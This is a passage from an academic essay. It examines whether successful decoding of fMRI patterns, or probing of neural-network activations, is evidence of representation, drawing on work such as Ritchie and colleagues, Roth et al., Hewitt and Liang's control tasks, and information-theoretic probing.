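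The fourth premise is that a linear classifier can stand in for that later stage. An idealised neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough, which is roughly what a linear classifier does. If a weighted sum separates the patterns, a single neuron that received them could separate them too. Some researchers build this idea into their definitions of representation. Ritchie and colleagues quote Kriegeskorte and Kievit, who call a property explicitly represented if a linear combination of the neurons' activities can recover it.

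Together, the premises make decoding look like a simple model of what the brain does next. The classifier shows that the information is present and extracts it as a neuron would. The information is therefore in a usable format, which is enough for representation on the informational view.

The fourth premise also explains why researchers distrust more powerful classifiers. Kamitani and Tong warned in 2005 that the results of a nonlinear method might reflect the tuning of the algorithm rather than that of the neurons. A powerful enough nonlinear classifier could detect dogs from retinal activity, but nobody would conclude that the retina represents dogs. Linear classifiers are supposed to be safe because they can do much less.

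### Greedy classifiers

Ritchie and colleagues dispute the fourth premise. A linear classifier may combine its inputs much as a neuron does and still use differences that no neuron uses. They call such classifiers "informationally greedy". Training adjusts a classifier to separate the conditions, but does not restrict it to the differences that matter to the brain.

A calculation shows how little a linear classifier needs. Suppose each of 200 voxels responds slightly more to one of two gratings than to the other. The usual measure of such a bias is *d*′, the difference between the two average responses divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Let *d*′ be 0.1 for every voxel. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best classifier that uses one voxel has an accuracy of

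Φ(*d*′/2) = Φ(0.05) ≈ 0.52

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 52 per cent, a single voxel is almost useless. Now let a linear classifier add up all 200, with a minus sign for those that favour the left-tilted grating. If the noise is independent from voxel to voxel, the difference between the averages grows 200-fold while the noise grows only by the square root of 200:

*d*′ = √200 × 0.1 ≈ 1.41, and Φ(1.41/2) ≈ 0.76

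The classifier is now right 76 per cent of the time, and with 800 such voxels it would be right 92 per cent of the time. The weights don't even have to be accurate. If each has the correct sign but a random size between 0 and 1, the classifier is still right about 73 per cent of the time with 200 voxels. Ritchie and colleagues cite a similar old finding from psychology that linear models of decision-making do surprisingly well with more or less arbitrary weights.

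The classifier's calculated accuracy is the same whether the bias of 0.1 comes from cells that prefer one orientation, from the way the stripes meet the edge of the display, or from a slight shift of the participant's gaze.

Real voxels share some of their noise, so adding more of them helps less and less. *Motion Direction Biases and Decoding in Human Visual Cortex* (Wang, Merriam and colleagues, 2014) found that accuracy levelled off at about 100 voxels. But a classifier can also exploit shared noise. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe two voxels, where the first responds differently to two stimuli and the second carries no information about them. If the same noise affects both, the classifier can cancel some of it by subtracting the second voxel from the first. The second voxel then receives a large negative weight, and a researcher looking at a map of the weights might wrongly conclude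 that it responds to the stimuli.

Engineers who build brain–machine interfaces use classifiers to decode neural activity and move a cursor or a prosthetic limb, without asking whether the brain decodes its own signals by the same method. Ritchie and colleagues think decoding in cognitive neuroscience usually gives no better grounds for conclusions about representation than this engineering work does.

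### What the classifier reads in V1

V1 ought to be the dictum's best case, because single-cell recordings have long shown that its neurons are selective for orientation. But preferred orientations repeat about every two millimetres across human V1, so a voxel of that size or larger should contain cells with every preference. Researchers have proposed three explanations for why orientation can still be decoded from voxels.

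Haynes and Rees, like Kamitani and Tong, attributed successful decoding to slight biases in voxels that come from columns, which are clusters of cells that prefer the same orientation. *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns* (Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues, 2011) gives the second explanation, which relies on a much coarser pattern. V1 is laid out as a map of the visual field, and a voxel's preferred orientation depends on its place in that map. Voxels for positions above and below the point of gaze tend to respond most to vertical stripes, and voxels for positions to the left and right tend to respond most to horizontal ones. A classifier could then succeed by using this map-wide pattern, without any information from columns.

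The third explanation is that the coarse pattern comes from the edge of the stimulus. *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* (Roth, Heeger and Merriam, 2018) developed this idea from an earlier proposal by Carlson. Where a grating is cut off, the image contains orientations and spacings that the grating lacks, and the mixture depends on the angle at which the stripes meet the edge. Cells that respond to that part of the image respond to the mixture. Roth and colleagues simulated V1 voxels, each of which summed the responses of cells tuned to every orientation. When the gratings appeared in a ring around the point of gaze, the simulated voxels preferred stripes that pointed towards the centre, as real voxels do, even though such a sum might be expected to have no orientation preference.

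They then tested the explanation in the scanner. They multiplied the gratings by a contrast pattern that varied either with distance from the centre or with the angle around it. The model predicted that switching patterns would rotate each voxel's preferred orientation by 90 degrees, and the measured preferences did shift this way. When they trained a classifier on gratings with one pattern and tested it on gratings with the other, it scored below chance. When they shifted the labels by 90 degrees, so that "vertical" became "horizontal", accuracy rose to nearly the level it reached when training and testing used the same pattern.

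The cells' tuning had presumably not changed. The classifier had learned how the grating interacts with the contrast pattern, which on the training display could not be distinguished from decoding the cells' orientation tuning. Roth and colleagues' model predicts the same bias for gratings shown inside a ring, and they list both 2005 studies, by Haynes and Rees and by Kamitani and Tong, among those that used such displays.

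The dispute is not settled. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013) defend the claim in their title, *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, and Roth and colleagues could not rule out that their data also contained other orientation signals. But who is right hardly matters for the dictum, because neuroscientists already knew that V1 represents orientation and still could not tell from successful decoding which signals the classifier was using. In a less familiar brain area, they would have had only the decoding accuracy as evidence.

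### High accuracy in the wrong area, and failure in the right one

A defender of the dictum might restrict it to the area where decoding works best. Motion processing is a good test of this proposal. In monkeys, more than 85 per cent of neurons in area MT are selective for the direction of motion, and they are arranged in columns. Only 20 to 30 per cent of neurons in V1 are selective in this way, and they are not arranged in such columns. Motion should therefore be easier to decode from the corresponding human area, V5/MT+, than from V1.

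Seymour, Clifford and colleagues (2009), in *The coding of color, motion, and their conjunction in the human visual cortex*, showed people red or green dots that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise. According to Ritchie and colleagues, their classifiers reached 86 per cent accuracy in V1 but only 65 per cent in V5/MT+. Seymour and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from this gap, because the two areas may be organised differently. Yet they concluded that V1 explicitly codes combinations of colour and motion because they could decode those combinations from it, and there seems to be no clear reason for them to have been less cautious about this result.

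Wang and colleagues investigated what caused the difference. Five people watched dots drift in eight directions, and classifiers again decoded the direction better from V1 and its neighbours than from MT+, even with equal numbers of voxels. The early areas, unlike MT+, responded most strongly at the edge of the display where the motion began, so dots drifting to the right produced the most activity at the left edge. When the dots moved inside two small circular windows, the voxels' preferred directions changed to match the new edges. When randomly moving dots surrounded the windows, removing the contrast edge, the bias in V1 disappeared. Wang and colleagues concluded that the decoding of motion has "little or no dependence" on how direction-selective neurons are organised.

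Their explanation may not cover the figures from Seymour and colleagues, because the dots in that study rotated about the centre rather than entering at one side and leaving at the other. But it shows that the area with the highest accuracy need not be the one that specialises in the property.

Restricting the dictum to the best areas would also suggest that an area where decoding fails does not represent the property. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI*, tested that inference by comparing fMRI with single-neuron recordings in macaques, which have a set of cortical patches that respond to faces. The monkeys saw the faces of five men, each from five viewpoints, according to an account in Discover. A classifier could decode viewpoint from the fMRI signal in every patch, and the single-neuron recordings matched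 this result. The classifier could not decode identity from the fMRI signal in any patch, although neurons in the patches nearest the front of the brain carried a lot of information about identity. In one patch, AL, the neurons carried both kinds of information, but only viewpoint could be decoded from fMRI.

The likely reason is clustering. A voxel averages over many neurons, so it keeps a preference for viewpoint if neighbouring neurons share that preference, but loses preferences for identity if neurons that prefer different identities are mixed together. Identity can sometimes be decoded from fMRI, and *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports doing so in humans with a pair of famous faces. Whether a classifier succeeds may depend on how neurons with different preferences are laid out, but a representation can work well with either layout.

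In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard describe the "problem of null results" as one of four challenges to using MVPA as evidence of representation. A classifier may fail to separate living from non-living things because the pictures were badly chosen, or because they were still pictures and film clips would have worked, and another kind of classifier might have succeeded. The voxels may also be too coarse. They estimate that a voxel three millimetres wide contains about 630,000 neurons, which could easily include separate populations whose differences disappear in the average.

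Better statistics do not remove the problem. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, a study of frontal and parietal areas that take part in many tasks, uses Bayes factors, which can provide positive evidence that decoding is at chance. This is better than assuming that every non-significant result means chance decoding. But it is evidence about what the classifier can read from the voxels, and the macaque results show that this can differ greatly from the information the neurons carry.

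### One pattern, several labels

Even if a classifier succeeds by reading a signal the brain uses, the experimenter still has to say what the signal is about. Gessell and colleagues imagine a neuroscientist who decodes LIVING and NON-LIVING from brain activity but dies before publishing. A second neuroscientist finds the pictures and the scans but not the labels. By coincidence, all the living things in the pictures are small and all the non-living things are large, so she decodes SMALL and LARGE from the same patterns with the same accuracy. Gessell and colleagues call this the *problem of cross-cut categories*. They compare it to W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past and cannot tell whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts".

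A third neuroscientist could show people large animals and small tools. Gessell and colleagues agree with this approach, but point out that the new labels may also coincide with some further category. They cite research on ventral temporal cortex as an example. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues reported distinct patterns of activity there for faces, cats and several kinds of object, including bottles. Konkle and Oliva later found that activity in the region varies with whether an object is smaller or larger than a person, and Konkle and Caramazza found that it varies with whether the object is animate. The pattern that Haxby and colleagues associated with bottles might therefore be a response to small things, or to inanimate things.

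Gessell and colleagues concede that the problem probably affects almost any neuroimaging technique. Researchers can reduce it in practice, because each well-designed experiment eliminates some of the rival labels. But the argument does rule out inferring content directly from one successful classification, which the dictum would allow.

Their *problem of misrepresentation* uses the same two neuroscientists. Suppose the classifier assigns a cow to the class that one calls "non-living" and the other calls "large". The first would say that the brain has mistaken a living thing for a non-living one, and the second that the classification is correct, because cows are large. If the classifier assigns a building whose façade looks like a living thing to the class called "living" or "small", both would call this a mistake. But the first would say that the brain had taken a non-living thing for a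 living one, and the second that it had taken a large thing for a small one. The decoding results do not favour either interpretation. The classifier can also be wrong when the participant sees the object correctly, or right when the participant is wrong, so its errors are not a record of the brain's errors.

A reviewer suggested analysing the trials on which participants make mistakes. If the activity on those trials resembled the activity for the thing the participant wrongly reported, it might count as misrepresentation. Gessell and colleagues call the idea intriguing but doubt that it would be enough. Participants also make mistakes because they are tired or press the wrong button, and activity on an error trial that matched "non-living" would match "large" equally well.

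Gauthier and Ivanova (2018), in *Does the brain represent words?*, tested the worry about labels using fMRI data from an earlier study by Pereira and colleagues, in which people had read 384 sentences. Pereira and colleagues had trained a decoder to predict, from the brain activity, a vector built from the words of each sentence, and interpreted the result as decoding linguistic meaning. Gauthier and Ivanova object that claims of this sort "wildly overgenerate", because such vectors also capture word frequency, features of syntax, and relations such as that between "dog" and "animal". One could equally claim to have decoded syntax.

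To demonstrate this, they replaced the original vectors with ones from seven language-processing models, each designed for a different purpose. For instance, one translated English into French, one matched captions to images, one judged whether a sentence follows from another, and one classified the sentiment of a text. For each model, they trained a linear decoder to predict the model's vector for a sentence from a person's brain activity. They then ranked all 384 sentences by how close the model's vector for each was to the prediction. A perfect decoder would put the right sentence at rank 0, and guessing would put it at about 192 on average.

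Decoding beat chance for every model except the sentiment model. The best decoders ranked the correct sentence about 100th, and the top four did not differ significantly, although their models had been trained for different tasks. People reading a sentence in a scanner are not translating it into French, yet the dictum implies that their brain activity represents what the translation model represents, as well as what the caption model represents.

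The vectors of the four best models could largely be predicted from one another, so all four probably share some information with the brain activity. Gauthier and Ivanova accept this but say the neuroscientist learns only that the brain is solving some problem that the models' tasks have in common. They recommend that researchers commit to a particular task and to a mechanism that produces or uses the supposed representation. As an example, they cite a study by Kay and colleagues, who predicted responses in visual cortex with a model based on the filters that early visual areas were already thought to apply. The model's success supported a claim about how the cortex processes images, which is more specific than the claim that the cortex "represents images".

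The remaining challenge from Gessell and colleagues, the *problem of orthogonalization*, arises when a researcher applies a trained classifier to something new. Suppose a classifier trained on cats and dogs relies on friendliness to separate them, since both are furry, living household pets and those features don't help. Given a friendly-looking teddy bear, it will confidently output "dog". Given a rabbit that is equally friendly and aloof, it will be at chance between "cat" and "dog", even though a rabbit has much more in common with a dog than a teddy bear does.

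An output near chance can therefore mean that the new item resembles both categories or that it resembles neither. In a memory study, if a classifier's output doesn't favor either of two associated pictures, the person may be recalling both or may have forgotten both. Many researchers now add a third, neutral class as a baseline, which helps to distinguish these cases, but they still don't know which features set the neutral class apart.

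Gessell and colleagues direct this challenge, like the one about null results, at a weak notion of representation that requires only covariation. The challenge does not refute that notion outright, because it depends on what covariation means. They take it to mean that the pattern occurs only when the thing represented is present, so a single teddy bear confidently classified as a dog is a counterexample. On Shea's definition of correlational information, the pattern need only change the probability that a dog is present, which it can do even if it occasionally occurs for teddy bears. The example is better taken as a warning about applying a classifier to stimuli outside the range it was trained on.

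### Whether anyone believes it

Ritchie and colleagues cite statements by leading figures in the field to answer the common objection that no careful scientist infers representation from successful decoding. They quote Woolgar and colleagues, who wrote that conventional fMRI had made it difficult to determine the "representational content" of certain frontal and parietal regions, but that MVPA could examine the question. They also quote King and Dehaene, who presented training a classifier at one moment and testing it at another as a way to understand how mental representations change.

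Some papers still treat successful decoding as evidence of representation, despite this criticism. *Canonical template tracking*, a more recent paper on methods, states that above-chance decoding "informs us of the content of brain representations". *The action effect was not affected by cognitive load*, which used scalp electrodes, treats higher accuracy in decoding a target's orientation as evidence of a more robust neural representation. Comparing conditions within the same people is safer than comparing V1 with V5/MT+, but accuracy can also rise because the signal is less noisy or better aligned in time.

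*Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* uses the stronger term, "representation", for a decoding result. In 20 people blind from birth, a classifier distinguished blocks of nouns from blocks of verbs in area V5/MT with an average accuracy of 54.3 per cent. It did not beat chance in the same area in 20 sighted people, and the difference between the groups was significant. This is evidence that the area responds differently to language in people who have never seen. But in the earlier calculation, a few voxels with tiny biases were enough to produce a similar accuracy, and we cannot tell from the accuracy whether the biases relate to grammatical class or to something correlated with it.

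Other researchers have accepted that successful decoding does not show representation. *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex* criticises the tendency to equate decodability with representation, and reserves the term "representation" for information that also influences later processing. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, a tutorial, says only that successful decoding implies that the brain is sensitive to the boundary between the decoded categories.

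Not every decoding study depends on the dictum. Ritchie and colleagues describe two that don't. Harrison and Tong decoded a remembered stimulus from V1 long after it had disappeared, to find out whether the brain uses V1 to hold visual information in memory. Williams and colleagues presented objects at the edge of vision and decoded their shape from the part of V1 that serves the centre of gaze, which suggested that higher areas were sending signals back. Both studies are about where and when information is available, so neither requires the claim that V1 represents objects.

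### How strong the evidence is

A better defence is that decoding is one strand of evidence among several. Kriegeskorte and Douglas take a similar position, although Ritchie and colleagues quote Kriegeskorte among those who hold the dictum. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas, activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. A decoder tests whether the information is present in a certain format. It reveals "the products, not the process" of the brain's computation, and the success of any single model does little to constrain theories.

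Ritchie and colleagues also allow that decoding can contribute to a case for representation when other evidence agrees, but how much it contributes is still disputed. By Bayes' theorem, success is strong evidence for representation only if it is much more likely when the area represents the property than when it doesn't. Suppose a researcher initially thinks an area is equally likely to represent the direction of motion or not. If decoding succeeds in 90 per cent of areas that represent the direction and in 5 per cent of those that don't, success should raise the probability from 50 to about 95 per cent. If it also succeeds in 60 per cent of those that don't, because of edges and similar biases, the probability should rise only to 60 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real rates, but the experiments on V1 and MT+ suggest that the rate of misleading successes is not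 low.

Researchers can lower that rate by testing the classifier on stimuli that differ from those used in training. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that training a classifier on one picture of a cat and one of a dog, then successfully testing it on new scans of the same two pictures, shows almost nothing about the code, because the two pictures produce different patterns even in the retina. Using more pictures does not help if the same ones appear in training and testing. If the classifier also works on pictures of other cats and dogs, a purely pictorial explanation becomes less likely. To find out whether the region relies on the shape of the ears or of the eyes, researchers could test the classifier on artificial images that have only one of these features. Roth and colleagues used the same strategy when they changed the contrast pattern between training and testing, and their classifier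 failed.

Such tests can show that a classifier relies on information about the category "cat" rather than some accidental feature of the pictures, but not that the rest of the brain uses that information. Ritchie and colleagues therefore propose linking the structure of the activity to behaviour, which depends on how the brain decodes its own signals.

### Representation as whatever can be recovered

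One could also save the dictum by changing what "represents" means. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose to define a neural code by what can be recovered from it. (Kamitani is the Kamitani of the early study of orientation.) They want an account of dreams, illusions and mistakes, in which the content of brain activity differs from the stimulus that caused it. Let *h* be a pattern of activity and π a *readout*, a procedure that takes patterns as inputs and gives signals, such as "dog", as outputs. Then

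*h* represents *s* if and only if π(*h*) = *s*

The definition does not mention what caused *h*. If a decoder trained on waking activity outputs "dog" for a sleeping person's brain activity, that activity represents a dog, although no dog is present. The definition also allows for error. If someone sees a rope and reports a snake, and π is her report, then her visual activity represents a snake and misrepresents the object, whose true category is "rope". The only further condition is that the brain and the readout together get at least two different signals right on other occasions, which excludes a readout that always gives the same answer.

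On this definition, many different patterns can represent one thing. Onoo and colleagues measured how many in artificial networks. They recorded a network's activations for an image, added noise to them, and searched for the image whose own activations best matched the result. In the lower layers of VGG19, a network that classifies images, the search recovered the original image almost perfectly even when the noisy activations had a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals. Some language models gave similar results with text, but GPT-2 did much worse. They define an input's *representation size* as the greatest distance from the original activations at which recovery still works. It was larger for images that VGG19 classified correctly than for images it got wrong, and zero for images of random noise.

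Representation size looks like a useful measure of how redundant a network's code is. As an account of representation, the definition makes the inference from decoding trivially valid, but only relative to the chosen readout. The experiment by Roth and colleagues shows why this is a problem. Suppose π is a classifier trained on gratings with one contrast pattern. When a person sees a vertical grating with the other pattern, π will tend to output "horizontal", so her V1 activity misrepresents the grating under this definition, even though she may see it perfectly well. If π is instead a classifier trained on the second pattern, the same activity represents the grating correctly.

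Onoo and colleagues could reply that the person's own report is the readout that matters here, as it is in the case of the rope. That is sensible, but it abandons the idea that any recoverable information is enough, and they would need a reason to prefer one readout to another. There is no special reason to prefer the search they used on artificial networks either, since it runs the network forwards repeatedly to find a matching input, which no later layer does. The dictum's fourth premise was supposed to settle whether a given readout resembles the one that the brain or network itself uses.

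## Probing artificial networks: what a successful probe shows

Probing artificial networks avoids some of the problems that make fMRI decoding hard to interpret. Researchers record the activations themselves, not a blood signal averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the probe receives exactly the vector that the next layer receives. A null result cannot come from the layout of the neurons, as it did for faces in the macaques. But a linear probe, like a linear classifier of voxels, uses any information that helps separate the labels, and those labels can coincide with other properties of the input, just as LIVING coincided with SMALL. The problem with decoding dogs from the retina is also worse here. Under weak assumptions, one can prove that a network's early layers already hold everything about a sentence that a probe could be used to find, so a successful probe may reveal more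 about sentences than about the network.

### What a low loss guarantees

Let *Z* be the property of interest, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and let *h* be the activation vector. The entropy

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

measures the uncertainty about *Z* before anyone looks at the activations. It is 1 bit for a property with two equally likely values. The mutual information between *Z* and *h* is then

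*I*(*Z*;*h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*)

Researchers cannot calculate *H*(*Z*|*h*), the uncertainty that remains, because they do not know the true probability *p*(*z*|*h*) of each label given each vector. A probe gives them an estimate, *q*(*z*|*h*). The probe's cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ *q*(*z*|*h*) over the correct labels, so it is high when the probe gives correct labels a low probability. As Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show, the expected loss has two components:

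loss = *H*(*Z*|*h*) + average KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The expected loss therefore cannot be lower than *H*(*Z*|*h*), which gives

*I*(*Z*;*h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − loss

If the property has two equally likely values and the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits of information about it. If the loss is 1 bit, this lower bound falls to 0, although the activations may still carry the whole bit.

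As with any classifier, the loss must be measured on examples the probe was not trained on. The bound depends on the probabilities the probe assigns as well as on its accuracy. If a probe is right about the subject's number 95 per cent of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.95, the lower bound is 0.71 bits, the figure calculated earlier for the plural state. If an equally accurate probe always gives its answer a probability of 0.999, the bound is only 0.50 bits, because each mistake adds much more to the loss.

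A better probe can only raise the guaranteed amount of information, so Pimentel and colleagues advise researchers to use the best probe they can train, however complex. This contradicts the usual preference for simple probes. They see no difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure in the activations and one that has "just learned the task", because neither could succeed without the information. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the same bound to define activations as bearing information about a property when some probe achieves a low enough loss on new examples. Harding adds that success on new examples is evidence that the correlation is not a coincidence, a condition Shea sets for any information that a system can exploit.

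### Information that was already in the sentence

The word "love" is the subject of "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". Anyone who has the whole sentence can work out the word's role, so the sentence already contains that information. Processing the sentence cannot add to it, a result known as the *data-processing inequality*. If *S* is the sentence, *Z* is the word's role, and the network computes *h* from *S*, then the mutual information *I*(*Z*;*h*) cannot exceed *I*(*Z*;*S*).

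Pimentel and colleagues go further and argue that the two are equal. They assume that no two sentences, and no two positions in a sentence, ever produce exactly the same vector. The assumption is mild if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from the vector, so the network has lost nothing:

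*I*(*Z*;*h*) = *I*(*Z*;*S*)

This argument holds whether the network's weights are trained or random. A perfect probe would find the same amount of information about a word's grammatical role in the printed sentence as in every layer that has combined the word with its context, so the result would be a fact about English rather than about the network.

Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much information real, imperfect probes could extract. They compared a multilingual version of BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole sentence at once, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. If nothing is known about an English word, there are 3.61 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech. The best probe reduced this to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT, so context contributed only 0.16 bits. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's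 advantage in English was 0.55 bits, or 12 per cent of the total uncertainty, the largest among the eleven languages.

In Basque, probes did slightly worse at identifying parts of speech from BERT vectors than from fastText vectors. BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information, since one can in principle recover the word from its BERT vector and then look up its fastText vector. The shortfall must come from the probes, which had only about 73,000 Basque words to learn from. The method was designed to measure the amount of information, but its results also depended on how easily a probe could learn to extract it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should concentrate on ease of extraction and define it more rigorously.

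Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define encoding and decodability separately. An internal state φ *encodes* a property *M* if the mutual information between them exceeds some threshold. This definition does not involve a probe. A family of readouts *decodes* *M* if at least one member of the family can predict *M* from φ with an expected loss below a stated tolerance. Decodability therefore depends on the state, the family of readouts and the tolerance.

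They use a small example to show that a state can encode a property that no readout can decode. Let *M* be a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the state be φ = *M*². The state fixes the size of *M* but not its sign, so any readout must give the same answer for 2 and −2. The best answer is always 0, which has an average squared error of 1, no better than guessing without the state. This result depends on how the readout is scored. A probe that output probabilities could divide them equally between 2 and −2, which would lower its cross-entropy loss. With such a loss, an encoded property can still be undecodable because the probes are limited, but not because the sign is missing.

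A second example shows that a network may not use information that a probe can decode. Suppose the network's state contains *M* and an unrelated number *Z*, but its decision depends only on the sign of *Z*. A probe can then read *M* perfectly, even though changing *M* would never change the decision.

Su and Zhang add that a probe can fail because there are too few examples, as well as because the information is missing or the probe is too weak. They audited a benchmark for recognising the intentions of drones from video, and their best readout of how fast a drone was approaching or receding had a correlation of only 0.080 with the true speed. But when they added artificial signals of known strength to the data, they found that their test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the low correlation was almost no evidence either way about whether the network encoded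 the speed.

### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to find out how much of a probe's success comes from what the probe itself learns. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word in about 40,000 sentences. They then created a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

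| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes predict the real tags almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also learns random labels very well. In the task of finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on random labels (93.0 per cent) than on real ones (92.3 per cent).

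Selectivity also ranked the layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising probes for memorising, because much of knowing a language consists of having memorised facts about individual words. They therefore consider a measure that favours probes that memorise poorly to be arbitrary. They also point out that the control task removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table, so the control task has little in common with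 the real one.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones, was misleading. Its method trains a prompt that gets the language model to supply the tag, instead of adding a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it the least selective of the probes compared by this measure. Another test in the same study had suggested that it was the most selective. The researchers questioned the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, since a trained language model may make even randomly assigned tags easier to learn.

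Control tasks can rule out the explanation that the probe has learned a list of words, but not other alternatives. In the invented example of the plural state, a probe that tracked the number of the noun nearest the verb, instead of the number of the subject, could still have excellent selectivity, because the nearest noun's number is a real property of the sentence.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort behind a probe's accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives each correct label *y* the probability *p*(*y*|*h*), she needs

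−Σ log₂ *p*(*y*|*h*)

bits, which is the probe's total cross-entropy loss. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must also cover the cost of giving him one. The total is the *description length* of the labels. A probe that succeeds by memorising thousands of arbitrary facts is expensive to send, and one that applies a simple rule is cheap.

In the easier version, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the labels for the first 0.1 per cent of the words uncompressed. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses hers to compress the next batch. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat this until Bob has the full set. If the activations have a clear structure, the probes learn it from the first few batches, and the remaining labels take very few bits to send.

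Voita and Titov repeated the experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers. On the first layer, accuracy was 97.5 per cent for real tags and 91.9 per cent for random ones. The description lengths differed much more, at 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, or about 0.09 and 0.5 bits per word. They calculated these lengths by a method that includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. On layer 0, the vectors that ELMo assigns to words before taking account of context, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, by 96.3 to 93.7 per cent, but the description length was still greater for the random tags, at 267 kilobits against 163. The two methods of calculating description length gave similar results, and changing the size of the probe altered the description lengths much less than the accuracies.

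Description length measures how easily a new probe, trained on labelled examples, can extract information from a representation. But the network's next layer was trained together with the layers before it, on far more text than any probe receives, so it may easily use a code that a new probe needs many examples to learn.

### Usable information

Another response keeps the language of information theory but limits who is doing the reading. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the example of an encrypted message. It may have high mutual information with the sender's plans, but an opponent without the key cannot learn anything from it. The theory therefore defines information relative to a family *V* of predictors, such as all linear probes. In the compact form that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives, the usable information in *X* about *Y* is

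*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y*|*X*)

Here *H*_V(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can achieve when given *X*, and *H*_V(*Y*) is the lowest that any member can achieve without *X*. If the family contains every possible function, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose an activation vector has two elements, each independently and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the property is whether their signs match. The vector determines the property, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But neither element is correlated with the property on its own, so the best linear probe ignores both and outputs a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 1 bit, which means the information usable by linear probes is zero. A probe with a small hidden layer can bring the loss close to zero, so probes of that kind can use almost the whole bit. *Bridging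 Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point more generally, stating that a highly nonlinear code can have high total information and low usable information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network processes its input, just as decrypting a message makes it useful to more people. If an earlier layer multiplies the two elements and passes on the product, a linear probe on the next layer will recover the whole bit. Results about successive layers can therefore be interesting even though the sentence contained all the information from the start. The theory makes Level 2 claims, about representations as usable, precise, but only relative to a family of probes. A statement like "layer 12 carries 0.8 bits about part of speech" is incomplete without that family, and the researcher has to choose it because the theory doesn't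 specify which one to use.

### Probing practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use control tasks, but now often adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original method and gives each word a random part of speech. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to the right answer when researchers transplant them. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore built one control in which all states from a given position share a random label, and another in which they shuffled the real labels among the states at each position.

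Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Chance is 0.5. The real probes scored higher than probes trained on labels shuffled within each position, by an average of 0.284 in the language model LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. All 50 real probes had an advantage, which position alone cannot explain.

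In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing results with a control baseline, using the simplest adequate probe, reporting all layers instead of just the best one, and repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. They also want researchers to intervene on the network before claiming that it uses the probed property. They see probing mainly as a way to generate hypotheses for such experiments.

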